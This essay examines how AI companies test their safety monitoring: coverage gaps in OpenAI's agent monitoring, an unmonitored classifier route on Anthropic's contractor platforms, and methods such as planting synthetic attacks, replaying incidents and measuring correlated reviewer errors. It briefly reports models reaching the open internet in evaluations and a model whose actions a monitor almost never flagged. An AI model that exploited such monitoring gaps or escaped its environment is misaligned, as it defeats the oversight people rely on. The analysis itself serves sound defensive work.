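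METR estimated that 99.2% of the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used strong models through OpenAI's Responses API, the estimate was only 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). At that coverage, a monitor that catches 80% of the harmful runs it examines would catch only 60% to 75% of all harmful runs. The testers also found a flaw that could have let hundreds of agent actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the testers have not verified this.

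Outsiders can't make such estimates from a company's own account. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the company's logs were complete. The office of US Rep. Casar raised a similar problem with Anthropic's search of 141,006 evaluation runs. It asked which models, dates and types of evaluation the search covered, and whether there were more incidents than the three found, which there were.

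A list of routes at least makes deliberate gaps visible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists the company's models and their users in a table. It states that Anthropic does not currently monitor usage of Claude Gov, a version for national security work on classified networks. All of Claude Gov's users have security clearances, which may or may not be an adequate substitute for monitoring.

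The list can't include a route that nobody thought of. Companies can reduce this danger by making unmonitored use harder. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

### The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms

The February report overlooked one route, the human feedback platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. The company had not considered these platforms a source of risk. In May 2025, it released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any of the platforms' traffic until April 2026.

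About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web traces the fault to a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. The system therefore recorded no flags and sent nothing to reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out someone trying to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

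A route with its logging switched off looks the same to reviewers as a route that nobody misuses. A daily test message from a contractor account would have exposed the fault within a day, because the system would have neither blocked nor logged the message.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected messages. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged, staff read the 62 that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor red-teaming, plus 30 of the 378 from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both legitimate and harmful purposes. The review is good evidence about the 62 transcripts if the readers knew enough biology to judge them. Anthropic appears to have relied on the source of the 757 transcripts from its own teams.

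The 30 red-teaming transcripts sampled from the 378 show very little. If an infiltrator had produced three of the 378, a random sample of 30 would have had a 78% chance of missing all three.

Reading all 378 might not have settled the matter either. A red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous help, so an infiltrator's transcript could look just like a colleague's. Staff would have had to check whether each request fitted the person's assignment and whether the model's answer contained anything dangerous.

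A bigger uncertainty is how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Suppose there was an independent chance *r* that Sonnet 5 would flag, and staff would recognise, each harmful transcript that came from outside Anthropic's own teams and the red-teaming exercises. The chance of finding none of *k* such transcripts is then (1 − *r*)ᵏ. The table gives the largest *k* for which that chance is at least 5%.

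| Combined recall of the scan and the readers, *r* | Harmful transcripts that could remain |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |

The Next Web gives no recall figure for the scan, so it is unclear which row applies. If Sonnet 5 consistently failed to recognise one type of request, the review cannot put an upper limit on how many requests of that type remain. The scan covered people's messages, whereas Anthropic has found that its classifiers work better when they read requests and answers together.

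Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That may well be right, but the length of most conversations is weak evidence about the few that could cause harm. The company could strengthen its case by having biologists write 100 harmful transcripts, mixing them with the real conversations and counting how many of the 100 Sonnet 5 flags.

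The company also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Another incident on the same platforms gave it further reason to think so. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem only through an outside tip, after the access had been open for several weeks, and then contained it within 90 minutes.

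thezvi still considers the August report moderately good news, having expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to disclose them. That seems fair, since a company that never looked for such gaps would have had none to report.

### Planting known cases at the start

Planting known cases in the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers. To test the software too, a team has to plant the cases where ordinary traffic enters and follow them through every stage. In the invented deployment, a company that published only the classifier's result would report 94% recall, although people would act on only 68% of the planted cases.

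Anthropic and OpenAI both test their offline monitoring of internal agents with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harmful actions a misaligned model might take. GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts reach a person. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection.

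The appendix to Anthropic's February report describes automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers internal usage more broadly, with separate sections on evaluating the monitors and on monitoring during training and evaluations. Detection rates from the two reports are hard to compare because a monitor that covers more kinds of work will face different cases. A team that wants to know whether its monitoring has improved should run the old and new versions on the same cases.

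Planting cases takes little reviewer time if the team spreads them out. Planting twenty a day would add about 17 to the queue of 1,085, and after ten days the team could estimate the recall of the whole process to within about 6.5 percentage points. The team has to mark the planted cases with a label hidden from reviewers, so that it can remove them before an innocent person is banned or reported to the police. It also has to keep them out of the classifier's training data, or later tests will be too easy.

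An overall score can hide a complete failure on one type of harm. If 90 of 100 planted cases are fraud and 10 are specialist biology, a system that catches all the fraud and none of the biology scores 90%. The team needs a separate score for each type of harm. GovAI warns that these scores are informative only if the planted attacks resemble real ones.

### Replaying past incidents

Records of real incidents avoid some of that artificiality. In a replay, the team feeds a saved record to the current monitoring system and checks whether the system raises a flag, and at which step. Timing matters for a run that lasted 30 hours, because someone might be able to intervene after a flag in the second hour but not after one in the last. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and runs red-team exercises.

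A successful replay shows that the software would flag the same incident again, but it is much weaker evidence about future incidents, partly because there are so few past incidents to replay. At 95% confidence, a system that flags four out of four could still miss up to 53% of similar incidents, and one that flags ten out of ten could still miss up to 26%.

Incidents may also have a common origin. The same outside partner built all four evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*). Replaying those incidents would test the monitoring against faults in that partner's environments but would reveal little about how it handles other problems, such as an agent with too much access to a company database.

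A team can replay only incidents that somebody has already discovered. The 100% figure OpenAI reports on transcripts flagged by employees has the same weakness. Engineers have usually studied the known incidents too, and may have adjusted the monitor until it caught them. Withholding a few incidents from the people who build the monitor gives a fairer test. A replay also can't show whether an intervention would have worked, because the agent in the recording doesn't react to it.

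### Rereading the software's verdicts

Planted and replayed cases both come from outside the day's traffic. To see how the software handles current conversations, people have to review a sample of the ones it has judged. They should reach their own verdict before seeing the software's, to avoid automation bias.

Suppose people reread 500 of the model reviewer's verdicts each month, half on conversations it escalated and half on conversations it cleared. This takes about seven reviewer-days. About 20 of the 250 escalated conversations will be harmful, which is enough for a useful estimate of precision. But a harmful conversation will appear among the 250 cleared ones only about once in 42 months, so an audit of this size can't measure the model reviewer's recall.

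The audit is better at finding common faults in how the software reached its verdicts. For example, the model reviewer may have received only the first part of a long record, or its explanation may refer to something the user never wrote. If 5% of verdicts rest on an incomplete record, a random sample of 100 verdicts has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. The sample doesn't need to contain any harmful conversations, because the fault would affect harmless ones too.

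Having people reread a sample of the software's verdicts won't catch mistakes that those people would also make. If general reviewers can't distinguish weapons research from biology coursework, they will confirm the software's mistaken verdicts, and the audit will show high agreement. A specialist should read at least some of the sample.

### When two reviewers miss the same cases

Companies often add a second automated reviewer to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether their errors are correlated. Let each reviewer miss a share *m* of harmful conversations, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. If a flag from either one is enough to send a conversation onward, the share that both miss is

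*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of cases (*m* = 10%), they both miss 1% of cases when their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always fail on the same cases (*ρ* = 1).

Reviewers can make the same errors because of a single difficult subject. Suppose 8 of the 100 harmful conversations a day involve specialist biology that neither of two reviewers recognises. Each reviewer also misses 2 of the other 92 at random, so each has 90% recall, as does a third reviewer with the same weakness.

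| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if errors are independent | Missed by all, if they share the biology weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 8.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 8.001 |

The second reviewer catches nearly all the random misses, and the third adds almost nothing. A team that assumed the reviewers' errors were independent would expect three reviewers to miss one harmful conversation every ten days, but they actually miss 80.

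Language models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

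*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

These results are a good reason not to assume that errors are independent, but they don't provide a value of *ρ* for monitoring. The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while a monitoring team needs to know how often both are wrong at once. The models in both studies are also old.

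A team can use its own planted cases to measure how often two reviewers miss the same ones. If each reviewer misses 40 of 400, independent errors would put about 4 cases in both sets of misses. If the actual number is 22, the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The test needs planted cases because, in ordinary traffic, the team can't tell a harmful conversation that both reviewers missed from a harmless one.

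The problem matters particularly for monitoring misbehaving agents, because companies often build the monitors from their own internal models. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) want independent evaluators inside AI companies to test whether the monitors can be trusted, separately from whether they cover every deployment and can detect a rogue one. A monitor that can detect a rogue deployment may still be unsuitable if it shares the faults of the model it watches.

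A related model can sometimes be useful as a reviewer. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the draft of the August Risk Report. According to The Next Web, Claude judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. This example shows that a model can find faults in its own maker's safety assessment, but it doesn't show how many faults the model missed.

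A second reviewer that sees different evidence from the first is more likely to make different mistakes. For user misuse, the second reviewer might examine account histories or reports from victims instead of the conversation. A biologist who reads a small sample of biology conversations may also find more of what two language models both missed than a third model that reads all of them.

### Repeating the tests after each change

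Test results can become outdated as soon as the company replaces either the monitored model or the monitoring model. A company that had tested Anthropic's offline monitor only on the attack by Claude Opus 4.7 would have badly overestimated how well the monitor worked on Claude Mythos 5, whose actions it almost never flagged. Planted agent records therefore have to include runs by the new model.

When the monitor changes, the team should compare verdicts case by case as well as comparing total scores. Suppose the old and new monitors read the same 400 planted conversations:

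| | New monitor catches | New monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor catches | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| Old monitor misses | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

The new monitor's recall is 87%, compared with 85% for the old one. But if the 20 cases that only the old monitor caught are all threats to life and the 28 that only the new one caught are spam, the change has made the monitoring worse. One person can read the 48 cases where they differ in four hours. The team also needs to run both monitors on ordinary traffic, because a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 0.02% would almost double the human queue.

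Changes to settings and products need the same checks, since a setting caused the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The team can automatically send the test message for each route every day and run the planted cases before each release. If the team reuses the same cases for too long, engineers will gradually tune the monitor to them without necessarily improving it on others. Replacing some cases each time reduces this effect, and keeping the rest lets the team compare results with earlier ones.

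Outside tests go out of date as well. Rein and Kaufman published their summary on 22 October, but the exercise covered OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July and left out changes that were in progress at the time. Their coverage estimates are strong evidence that gaps existed in July, but much weaker evidence of their current size.

Repeated testing matters more as models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, a trend the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. This trend weakens both human and automated reviewers, because they use that reasoning to judge what a model is trying to do. A team can measure how much its monitoring depends on written reasoning by running the planted agent records with and without it and comparing recall.
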